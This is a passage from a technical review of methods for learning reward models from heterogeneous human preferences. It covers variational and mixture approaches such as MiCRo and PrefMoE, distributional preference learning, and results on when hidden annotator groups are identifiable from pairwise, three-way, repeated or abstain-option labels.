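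The learned vectors also look unstable. With eight numbers per worker, the strongest similarities that Shashidhar and colleagues list are 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random vectors of that length would produce, on average, about two values this extreme among the 210 pairs of workers. With 16 numbers per worker, the strongest listed values are only 0.45 and −0.38, for different pairs of workers. If the vectors captured lasting differences in taste, the same workers should be similar at both lengths.

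### Variational preference learning

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each annotator by a hidden vector $z$ that can take any value. The reward model receives this vector along with the prompt and response. Annotators with nearby vectors get similar rewards, and researchers don't have to choose a number of clusters.

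A second network, the encoder, reads several labelled pairs from one annotator and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid D_h)$ over that person's vector. Training adjusts both networks to maximize, over all annotators,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\Big[\sum_{i\in D_h}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+,z)-r(x_i,y_i^-,z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards vectors that explain the annotator's choices. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It penalizes the encoder for moving away from a standard starting distribution $p(z)$, so when there is little evidence about an annotator, their distribution stays broad and near the average. The encoder plays the same role as $\gamma_{hk}$ in soft EM, except that it produces a distribution over a continuous space and learns to compute it in one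 pass. A new user can therefore get a personal reward function from a few labels, without retraining. The width of the distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and Poddar and colleagues use it to choose the most informative next question.

Personal reward functions can differ in scale, because comparisons constrain the difference between two rewards but do little to fix their overall size. Rewards may vary ten times as much for one user as for another, and a policy trained on all of them together would mostly serve the users whose rewards vary most. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw rewards with bounded ones, using a model that predicts how often a response would win a comparison.

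They tested the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks in which users had conflicting preferences. On the language tasks, they report 10 to 25% better reward prediction than earlier methods, and the vectors of users with opposing preferences were clearly separated.

Kim and colleagues found the continuous approach weaker when labels were scarce. They rebuilt it for their robots and compared it with PREC on 30 scripted annotators with 50 or 100 labels each. Controllers trained on three or five PREC clusters satisfied annotators better on every robot when labels had no errors, and the pattern largely held after the experimenters altered 16% or 28% of the labels. They attribute this to the small number of labels per person, which leaves each vector poorly determined. The small number of people probably matters too, because the encoder has to learn how label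 histories relate to preferences from only 30 histories, one per annotator, while PREC only has to sort the 30 people into a few groups.

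## Mixtures of reward models for anonymous comparisons

Anonymous comparisons have no annotator IDs, so they can't be grouped by annotator, and a single choice is little evidence of who made it. Methods for such data either fit several reward functions to the whole dataset at once or estimate how much each response's reward varies.

### The mixture likelihood

Shen and colleagues assume that each label comes from one of $K$ hidden groups. Group $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$, and a comparison for prompt $x$ comes from that group with probability $f_k(x)$. The probability of the recorded choice is then

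$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sum_k f_k(x) = 1.$$

MiCRo starts from a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters and trains $K$ heads on it. Each head computes a reward as a weighted sum of the frozen model's internal features. A small network, the router, computes each head's weight $f_k(x)$ from the prompt. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over all pairs.

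Each sum here contains a single label, unlike in EM over annotators. If two equally weighted heads assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the recorded choice, the pair is 80% likely to belong to the first group. Because the comparisons are anonymous, other labels from the same person can't be used to update that estimate.

To stop one head from taking all the weight, Shen and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

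$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\log f_k(x_i), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The penalty is the negative entropy of the weights, which is lowest when all heads have equal weight. With ten heads, putting all the weight on one raises the loss by 1.15 per pair compared with equal weights, which is more than the 0.69 loss from random guessing. The penalty also discourages unequal weights when the groups differ in size. With two heads, a 90/10 split adds 0.18 more per pair than an even one, so the fitted weights are poor estimates of how common each group is.

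### How groups show up in anonymous data

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how anonymous comparisons can contain evidence of preference groups. One annotator likes hot coffee and another likes iced coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who judged which pair. Suppose the first supplies 60% of the labels for each pair and both always pick the coffee closer to their favourite temperature. Then hot beats lukewarm, lukewarm beats iced, and hot beats iced, each in 60% of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two figures must predict 69% for the third, because its reward differences add up. The gap between that prediction and the observed 60% is evidence of a mixture.

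It appears only because the three comparisons share options. If each response appears in only one pair, a mixture model has to link comparisons through similar features instead, and its results depend on which reward functions the heads can express.

In the coffee simulation, a model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. Adding a hidden cluster variable separated the two annotators without using their IDs. The same approach failed when Dumoulin and colleagues ran a larger test on 32,768 pairs of sentences, with one simulated annotator who favoured short sentences and another who favoured long ones. They regard the problem as open and note that their approach also needs the number of clusters in advance.

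### The irreducible error of a single model

MiCRo's theorem puts a lower limit on the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model when the labels come from a mixture. Suppose every group accounts for at least a share $\rho$ of the labels on every prompt, and let $p_k$ be the probability that group $k$ chooses the first response. For any reward function $r$,

$$L(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}[\,p_k \mid x\,]\big)\Big] + H.$$

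- $L(r)$ is the expected loss, so more data cannot reduce it below the bound.
- $H$ is the average uncertainty left in a label when the group is known. Even a model that received the group label could not do better than this.
- The variance measures how much the groups' choice probabilities differ, counting each group equally. The inner average runs over pairs of responses to the same prompt.
- $\rho K$ is 1 when all groups are the same size and approaches 0 as the smallest group becomes rare.

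As stated, the bound can be trivial. The setup draws both responses independently from the same language model, so on average every group chooses the first response exactly half the time, and the variance is zero. The proof also works for each pair of responses separately, which removes the inner average and gives a useful bound.

In the earlier example of an 80% majority and a 20% minority who disagree about responses A and B, the best single model has a loss of 0.55, and a model given the group would have a loss of 0.36. The pair-by-pair bound guarantees a gap of at least 0.10, and the actual gap is 0.19.

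The proof assumes only that the model gives one probability per pair, so the bound also applies to the mixture's averaged prediction. In the example, the correct mixture and the single model both predict A with probability 0.76, so they have the same loss. A mixture can fit better across comparisons that share options, as in the coffee case, but closing the gap in the theorem requires some information about who is judging or by what standard.

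### Adjusting the weights with context

MiCRo's later stage supplies this information as a piece of text $c$ added to the prompt, such as an instruction that the assistant should give an expansive, detailed answer. The heads stay fixed and only the router changes. For each labelled example with context, the method computes target weights

$$\omega_k \;\propto\; f_k(x,c)\;\sigma(m_k)^{1/\tau},$$

where $m_k$ is the margin under head $k$. The router then trains to predict these targets from the prompt and context. The rule is a version of Hedge, an algorithm that weights experts by how well they have predicted so far.

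With $\tau = 1$, the formula matches soft EM's calculation of group membership. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the weighting almost all-or-nothing. At 0.001, if two heads start with equal weight, one that gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.80 gets nearly 300,000 times the weight of one that gives it 0.79.

### Tests on pooled rating dimensions

The main experiments used the pooled HelpSteer2 pairs described earlier, which cover five attributes, and pairs made the same way from RPR, which cover nine, including clarity, humour and scientific rigour. The researchers dropped ties and removed training pairs on which all attributes agreed, leaving 23,500 training pairs from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR.

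The hidden groups in these tests are rating dimensions rather than people. One rater can score an answer high for verbosity and low for correctness, so recovering the dimensions does not show that the method can recover types of annotator. The added context also nearly names the attribute, so it is easier to use than a real user's history.

MiCRo had five heads for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR. Choosing the best head for each attribute gave an average accuracy of 81.1% on HelpSteer2 and 92.1% on RPR, compared with 76.3% and 65.9% for a single reward model. This choice used the test labels, so the figures show only how well the best head captures each attribute. Letting the weights depend on the prompt improved average accuracy by a relative 1.1% on HelpSteer2 and 5.5% on RPR over a mixture with fixed weights.

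The next table shows the results when the router had to choose the right heads from context. The ensemble consists of several heads trained with equal weight. HyRe, an earlier method, reweights such an ensemble using labelled test examples. ARMO is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on separate attribute ratings.

| Method | Extra information | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | None | 76.3% | 65.9% |
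| Ensemble, best head | None | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | None | 76.0% | see below |
| MiCRo | 50 examples with context per attribute | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| HyRe | 16 labelled test examples per attribute | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| MiCRo's heads, reweighted by HyRe | 16 labelled test examples per attribute | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| ARMO | Over 500,000 attribute ratings | 71.1% | 84.0% |

On every attribute, the published RPR scores for the fixed-weight mixture match those of a model trained on HelpSteer2, so they are probably a copying error.

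MiCRo's 16-point lead over the single model on RPR partly reflects a weak baseline. A single head trained on HelpSteer2 scored 77.5% on the RPR test, and one trained on the large preference-700K collection scored 80.0%. Both beat the single head trained on RPR itself, evidently because pooling contradictory labels had damaged it. Trained on the same two datasets, MiCRo scored 81.3% and 81.1%. Its lead was only about one point with preference-700K, the training set most like what a developer would normally use.

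The ablations suggest that choosing the right head is harder than training one. On creativity in RPR, one head reached 90.3%, but the full method scored 62.8% with 50 context examples per attribute and 66.7% with 150, both below the single model's 68.1%. Too few heads lowered accuracy, while extra heads did little harm to the best scores but meant the router needed more examples. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, MiCRo scored 84.4% on RPR and 75.6% on HelpSteer2, compared with 62.2% and 74.7% for the single head.

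### What the heads specialize in

The ten RPR heads mostly capture a single contrast between plain, factual answers and imaginative ones, rather than corresponding to the nine attributes. Three heads score at least 90% on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy but at most 35% on creativity, storytelling and linguistic creativity. Six others show the reverse pattern, and one falls in between. Just two of the ten heads, with the better one chosen for each attribute, would give an average of 89.5%.

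The HelpSteer2 heads also fall into two sets. Three do well on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while the other two score 92 to 93% on verbosity but only 55 to 61% on correctness. Verbosity was one of the standards behind these labels, but in ordinary preference data a similar head could equally fit the bias-aligned pairs for length. We could not tell from its scores alone whether some people want long answers or raters mistake length for quality.

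Prompt topic can separate heads, just as it can separate clusters of annotators. In the first stage, the router takes only the prompt as input, and each head is a simple function of frozen features, so giving each topic its own head can raise the likelihood even if preferences don't differ.

Label noise can imitate a group exactly. Suppose all annotators share one reward function, with margin $m$ on some pair, and a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are swapped. The probability of the recorded label is

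$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is also the likelihood of a population in which a share $\varepsilon$ of people have exactly the opposite preferences. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a mixture could therefore find a spurious 10% minority who dislike every good answer. MiCRo's entropy penalty penalizes groups this small, but it would also penalize a real minority of that size.

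### Mixing rewards instead of probabilities

Some models with several heads average the rewards before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, do this for robot control, where people compare two stretches of movement. Four expert networks each score a movement $y$, and a router computes their weights $g_k$ from the movement itself:

$$r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(y)\, r_k(y).$$

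The result is a single, more flexible reward function. It gives a movement the same score regardless of who is judging, so it cannot represent two people who disagree about the same pair. MiCRo's lower bound therefore applies in full.

PrefMoE also penalizes one expert dominating, but it applies the penalty to the average weights in a batch. Individual movements can still be assigned almost entirely to one expert, as long as the average weight is spread across the experts. Without the penalty, a single expert came to dominate within 1,000 passes through the data.

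Robot controllers trained on PrefMoE's learned rewards scored higher on average than those trained on rewards from PrefMMT, which has the same architecture but only one expert. PrefMoE averaged 84.3 against 77.4 on six locomotion tasks and 55.0 against 48.6 on two mazes. On five manipulation tasks, it succeeded 74.6% of the time, against 73.4%.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of pairs fixed. PrefMoE and PrefMMT were about equal with 10 annotators, and PrefMoE was well ahead with 100. This may be because its experts capture differences between people, or because it handles noise better, since a larger pool of annotators may bring more of both. When the experimenters swapped an extra 30% of labels at random, which adds noise but no new preferences, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and PrefMMT kept 74%. The study does not compare the experts'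 weights with the annotators who gave the labels.

The explanation that routing helps only where annotators differ is also partly based on a mistake. The text cites the medium-sized maze as a case where PrefMMT wins, but PrefMoE's reported score there is higher (65.1 versus 60.4).

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Researchers can look for signs of hidden groups without assigning anything to a group. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was, which instructions they followed, or momentary errors in judgment.

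They prove that an ordinary reward model, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses, ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating another one. Borda count ignores how much the outcome matters to each person. In their example, a college admissions chatbot can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who qualify and −1 to everyone else. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 1.2, but a response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

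Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible rewards. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treats the reward as normally distributed. The probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2, the probability is 0.92 when both standard deviations are 1 and 0.68 when both are 3. A response of middling quality with a narrow spread should reliably beat bad responses and lose to good ones. If its results stay close to even against both, a wide spread fits better. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values instead of assuming a normal distribution.

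Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize a dataset with $r^2$, the variance of the mean rewards divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. A low $r^2$ suggests a lot of hidden context. They tested this measure on the HH dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

| Training data | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, fixed-values version |
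|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness pairs | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without labels | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling the two kinds of pair lowered $r^2$ in both versions. But the same helpfulness pairs have an $r^2$ of 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, so a single value means little without a comparison. A low value doesn't distinguish disagreement from carelessness either. The formula also treats the rewards of the two responses as independent draws, so it cannot show whether the people who like one response are the same people who dislike another, which is the pattern that defines a group.

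The spread can still be useful against prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. On these prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. The fixed-values version did so in 32.1% of cases when ranking by the mean, but in only 13.4% when ranking by the lowest 1% of each response's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with both rankings, two points below the ordinary model's.

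### Four groups from a table of sushi preferences

Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, infer groups from even less information. Their data are the shares $c_{rs}$ of people who prefer item $r$ to item $s$, with no individual records at all. They look for $g$ complete rankings with population shares $\omega_i$ that reproduce the table as closely as possible, by minimizing

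$$\sum_{r<s}\Big|\,c_{rs} - \sum_{i=1}^{g}\omega_i\, x^i_{rs}\Big|,$$

where $x^i_{rs}$ is 1 if group $i$ ranks $r$ above $s$ and 0 otherwise. They call this the mixture linear ordering problem. Their practical algorithm alternates between updating the rankings and updating the shares, starting from several random points.

They applied it to a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, after reducing the answers to 45 pairwise shares. One ranking left a total error of 15.39, two left 4.25, three left 2.16 and four left 1.21, or about 0.03 per pair. They settled on four groups:

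| Share | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 40.7% | Fatty tuna, tuna, tuna roll | Sea urchin |
| 30.9% | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, egg | Cucumber roll |
| 17.7% | Sea urchin, cucumber roll, tuna | Fatty tuna |
| 10.7% | Salmon roe, shrimp, sea eel | Squid |

The choice of four is a judgment call, since a fifth group would have removed another 39% of the remaining error.

The model separates the groups by assuming that everyone in a group has exactly the same ranking. If there were only one group, whose members varied around a shared ranking so that 80% of them placed fatty tuna above squid, the model would still need groups totalling 20% that rank squid higher. The third group may be partly a product of this assumption. Aledo and colleagues describe it as a compensatory counterweight to the dominant taste for fatty tuna. A Bradley-Terry mixture allows for variation within a group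 and could explain the same 80% with one group. The survey's individual rankings could have shown whether people really cluster this way, but the study does not compare the inferred groups with them.

On simulated data, the method recovered the groups when people stayed very close to their group's ranking and the number of groups was set correctly. With more variation, it estimated shares of 44%, 40% and 16% for groups that made up 57%, 29% and 14% of the population. When allowed four groups for a population with two equal ones, it fit the noise and split them into groups of 40%, 39%, 11% and 10%.

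A mixture that fits the data perfectly may not be the only one that does. In one of their examples, 70% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 40% prefer B to C. Both populations below produce exactly these percentages.

| Ranking | One population | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 40% |
| A, B, C | 10% | 30% |
| B, A, C | 10% | 10% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 20% |

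Nobody in the first population ranks C highest, while a fifth of people in the second do. Asking more people to compare two items at a time would not reveal which population they came from.

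## Which hidden groups the data can identify

A quantity is identifiable only if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. Populations with different rankings can produce the same table of pairwise percentages, and pooled preference pairs cannot show which of two features is spurious. More data of the same kind would not help in either case. When two populations would produce the same data, which one an algorithm infers depends only on its starting point or built-in assumptions.

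### Opposed groups cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues prove in two lines that anonymous comparisons cannot identify annotator types in general. Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, $r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where the vector $\psi$ lists the features and $\beta$ holds that person's weights. Half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, so whatever one half likes, the other half dislikes equally strongly. If the features of two responses differ by $d$, the share of people choosing the first is

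$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top d) = \tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$. Every comparison comes out at 50%, whatever $\beta$ is. A population split over length looks the same as one split over politeness, or one in which nobody cares about anything.

This problem also arises when the groups are unequal. Randomly swapped labels or careless annotators can look like a minority with opposite preferences. A population in which 80% of people have weights $\beta$ and 20% click at random gives the same percentages as one in which 90% have $\beta$ and 10% have $-\beta$, because one person with each set of weights together look like two random clickers. Anonymous two-way choices can therefore show, at best, how many more people hold a set of weights than hold its exact opposite.

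### One choice among three

Opposite preferences that cancel out in two-way comparisons can be detected when people choose among three options. Suppose a person picks option $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta^\top\psi_i}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to several options. A short, a medium and a long answer have length scores of −1, 0 and 1, and half the population has a weight of 2 on length while the other half has −2. People who like long answers pick the long one 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and the other half do the reverse. The pooled shares are 44% long, 12% medium and 44% short. With weights of 1 and −1 the medium answer would get 24%, and with no preferences it would get 33%. The medium answer's share therefore shows how divided people are, even though every two-way comparison of these answers would be evenly split.

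The general theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and co-authors proved it in 2012. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, a single choice per person from an unlimited number of people identifies the whole distribution of $\beta$, under four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three options.
- The features of each option vary freely over a region around zero, so that the data can separate one feature's effect from another's.
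- A person's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- The moments of the distribution of weights don't grow too fast, which holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

People need only name their favourite of the three options, not rank them all. The third condition fails when people write their own prompts or when a chatbot has already adapted its answers to each person. The theorem also assumes a particular formula for how people choose among the options. If people tend to pick the middle option as a compromise, the data would make them look less divided than they are.

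### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators, using 990 short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits, and an annotator's reward for it is that score times their weight for the trait. Each annotator has one of three personalities. The first (30% of the population) has weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), the second (30%) has the negatives of those weights, and the third (40%) has (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Each annotator made one choice, either between two phrases or among three.

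The table gives each method's accuracy. The last column weights the three personalities by their shares of the population.

| Method | First | Second (opposite of first) | Third | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| K-means, then DPO, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
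| K-means, then DPO, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Separate models for the true personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

The two-way results fit the cancellation argument. In two-way data, the opposed personalities together look like random clickers who make up 60% of the population, so only the third personality's preferences are detectable. Both the single model and EM-DPO predict that personality's choices fairly well but are close to guessing on the other two.

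Three-way choices help EM-DPO with the opposed personalities, but they close only about 15% of the gap between the single model and the models trained on true labels. They also slightly lower EM-DPO's accuracy on the third personality, contrary to the claim that EM-DPO with three-way choices does best on every measure. Part of the gain may come from extra information rather than identifiability, since picking a favourite out of three amounts to two comparisons. The gap is hard to interpret, because the models trained on true labels also had a large dataset. Still, a theorem about unlimited data evidently does not guarantee good clusters from a finite sample.

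### Many comparisons from each person

Two-way choices are enough to identify each person's preference weights when each person makes many choices and developers know who made each one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a person's choice equal $\beta^\top d$, where $\beta$ is the vector of that person's weights and $d$ is the difference between the two options' features. Each comparison therefore gives one linear equation in the weights. With $p$ features, $p$ comparisons with linearly independent values of $d$ determine all the weights.

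But each equation requires the probability of the person's choice, and a single label gives only weak evidence of it, so the method needs many more comparisons in practice. Even with known probabilities, PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per annotator could determine at most 19 weights. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that for realistic reward models, which have very many features, this method would need an essentially unlimited number of labels per person.

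Each person needs to make fewer comparisons when people's preferences share some structure. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each person has their own ideal point in a space of $p$ features and prefers whichever item lies closer to it, but that everyone measures distance in the same way. This shared measure has $p(p+1)/2$ unknowns, in addition to those for each ideal point. With ten features, one person alone would have to make at least 65 comparisons. With 55 people, 11 each can be enough, provided that there are at least 66 different items. These figures assume that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is, so they are lower limits for ordinary choices.

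### What a 50/50 split can mean

The results so far assume that every annotator has a fixed reward function and always has a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) drops both assumptions and considers one response pair at a time. It assumes only that each annotator has a stable type. On any occasion, the annotator may prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no strict preference. An annotator who has no strict preference but must choose picks either one with equal probability.

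For each annotator, let $m$ be the probability of preferring the first response minus the probability of preferring the second. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The average preference $\mu$ is the mean of $m$, and runs from −1 to 1.
- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ across annotators.
- The share $\alpha$ is how often people have no strict preference.

An anonymous label favours the first response with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. Unlimited labels therefore determine $\mu$, but they say nothing more about $\tau$ and $\alpha$ than that neither is negative and that

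$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \tau + \alpha + \mu^2 \le 1 .$$

The limits arise because someone who often has no preference can't also lean strongly to one side. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no tighter limits exist, by constructing a population for every point in this region. Three of its corners give an even split:

| Population | Persistent disagreement | No strict preference |
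|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random from one occasion to the next | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer the first response and half always prefer the second | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody ever has a preference | 0 | 1 |

A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalize the model in the second and ask a better question in the third. Any test that uses anonymous labels to tell apart two populations with the same $\mu$ has an error rate of at least one half on one of them.

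Less even splits are also consistent with a wide range of disagreement. In the earlier example of an 80% majority and a 20% minority, 76% of labels favour response A, so $\mu$ is 0.52. The persistent disagreement is 0.31, but the labels are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.73. They are also consistent with people having no strict preference up to 48% of the time.

### Asking the same person twice

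A second label from the same annotator on the same pair makes persistent disagreement identifiable. If +1 means an annotator chose the first response and −1 means they chose the second, two labels disagree exactly when their product is −1, so the probability of disagreement is $(1-\mathbb{E}[\text{product}])/2$.

For two different annotators, the labels are independent and each has mean $\mu$, so the expected product is $\mu^2$. For one annotator answering twice, each label has mean $m$. The expected product for that person is $m^2$, which averages to $\mu^2+\tau$ over the population. Therefore

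$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose different annotators disagree with each other 40% of the time and with their own earlier answers 15% of the time. The difference is 0.25, so the persistent disagreement is 0.5. Most of the disagreement here comes from stable differences between people. If annotators also contradicted themselves 40% of the time, the persistent disagreement would be zero.

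Asking people the same question twice does not determine $\alpha$, the share with no strict preference, because a person who flips a coin looks the same as a person whose preference keeps changing. It does give an upper limit, since people with no preference contradict themselves half the time. If 15% of repeated answers disagree, $\alpha$ is at most 30%.

The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their type is known. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do, which inflates $\tau$. Waiting longer between the two questions reduces this problem but gives opinions and moods time to change, and the formula counts those changes as noise. In the small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants did not favour the same side after three days in 32% of comparisons. Different annotators can disagree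 at most half the time in this model, so the average persistent disagreement in that retest could not have exceeded 0.36.

### Adding an abstain option

If annotators can say they have no preference, and do so honestly, the share of such answers is $\alpha$ and the remaining answers give $\mu$. Persistent disagreement stays unknown because the labels still don't show whether the people who chose the first response would choose it again. Repeats and an abstain option together identify all three quantities.

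A single "no preference" button mixes people who find the responses equally good with people who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons identify the share of people in each group. If each person also answers twice with the option to abstain, the data show whether people who abstain more often also tend to lean a particular way.

The abstain option matters more when people without a preference don't guess evenly between the two responses. Suppose 30% of people have no preference but always click on the longer response, while the others divide evenly. The longer response then wins 65% of comparisons although $\mu$ is zero. If developers don't know how people guess, they can't identify even the average preference. If 14% of people guessed this way, the longer response would win 57% of the time, about the rate at which a simple length rule matched the labels in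 Chatbot Arena. Nobody has shown that such guessing explains the Chatbot Arena result, but anonymous forced choices could not rule it out.

### How many labels this takes

Saravanan and colleagues also bound the number of labels needed to choose the right treatment for each response pair. Their rule asks for better feedback if $\alpha$ is above a threshold, personalizes if only $\tau$ is above its threshold, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any of these quantities and its threshold. For $Q$ response pairs, all decisions are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each pair has

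$$n_R \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_B \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_A \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta},$$

where $n_R$ counts annotators who answer twice, $n_B$ counts anonymous labels and $n_A$ counts labels with an abstain option. For a single pair with $\Gamma = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, that means about 15,300 people answering twice, 61,300 anonymous labels and 960 labels with an abstain option. Far fewer were enough in their simulations, which used 512 anonymous labels per pair and at most 64 of each of the other kinds. With both kinds the rule chose reliably, whereas with anonymous labels alone it stayed close to chance.

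No ordinary preference dataset has hundreds of labels per pair. With few anonymous labels, the simple estimate of $\tau$ is also too low on average, by 0.1 for an evenly divided pair with ten labels, but a small correction removes this bias. It is more realistic to estimate the average persistent disagreement over many pairs, since the identity also holds for averages. Suppose two people label each of 2,000 pairs and one of them labels it again later. With the 40% and 15% from before, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 0.05. A developer would then know how much of the disagreement in the dataset is stable, but not which pairs have stable disagreement.

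These tests use only synthetic data that follow the constructions in the proofs. They confirm that the estimators work when the assumptions hold, but they can't establish whether real annotators have stable types and answer independently the second time.

### Bradley-Terry mixtures over a fixed set of items

Anonymous choices between two items can identify hidden types when people's comparisons cover every pair in the same small set of items. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show this in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* for two types that each follow a Bradley-Terry model. With at least five items, the percentage of times each item is chosen over each other item determines both types' scores and their shares of the population, except in special cases that have probability zero if the scores come from a continuous distribution.

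Four items are too few to identify two types because there are more unknowns than percentages in the data. With $n$ items, each type has $n-1$ free score differences, and the share of the first type is one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. The data contain one percentage for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of items. With four items there are seven unknowns and six percentages, and with five there are nine unknowns and ten percentages. By the same count, $K$ types require at least $2K+1$ items, so five types would need at least 11, but the proof covers only two types.

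A system with enough equations can still have several solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as a system of polynomials and use computer algebra to check one numerical example. The example has exactly two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with its types swapped. A result from algebraic geometry extends this count to almost all other cases. Four items are enough if people choose among three of them or rank them all.

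The special cases include the opposed groups from the start of this section. For example, two equally sized groups may have opposite opinions of two items and be neutral about the rest. Every percentage is then 50%, whether one group likes both items and the other dislikes both, or each group likes one item and dislikes the other.

Another special case is a mixture of one real type and one group of random clickers, which is never identifiable. For example, 80% with weights $\beta$ and 20% clicking at random looks the same as 90% with $\beta$ and 10% with $-\beta$. Scores drawn at random would almost never be equal for every item, but careless annotators have equal scores because they don't read the answers. The theorem therefore leaves out a population that developers are quite likely to meet. It also assumes exact percentages, and telling apart mixtures close to a special case may take enormous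 amounts of data.

### Why flexible reward functions are different

The fixed-item result and the coffee example both rely on comparisons that share options, but most responses in preference data appear in only one pair. Each such pair gives at most one percentage, while a model with two types has two reward differences to estimate from it. If 76% of people choose A, an 80% majority might choose it with probability 0.9 and a 20% minority with probability 0.2. Equally, 60% might choose it with probability 0.9 and 40% with probability 0.55, or everyone might choose it with probability 0.76. A flexible neural network can represent any of these possibilities, and a different one for each pair.

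Three-way choices alone don't solve this problem. An isolated set of three responses gives two independent percentages, but describing two types takes four reward differences. The three-option theorem avoids this by assuming that the same few weights determine a person's reward for every response. Chidambaram and colleagues list extending the theorem beyond such linear rewards as an open question.

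If each reward function is a weighted sum of frozen features, as in MiCRo, it uses the same weights for every pair, so the set of unknowns is fixed again. The weights are informative only if people's preferences are weighted sums of those features, and groups with exactly opposite preferences still cancel out.

If everyone is of one type but their choices depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model, the choice percentages won't fit a single set of scores, and a fitted mixture model may include a second type that doesn't exist.

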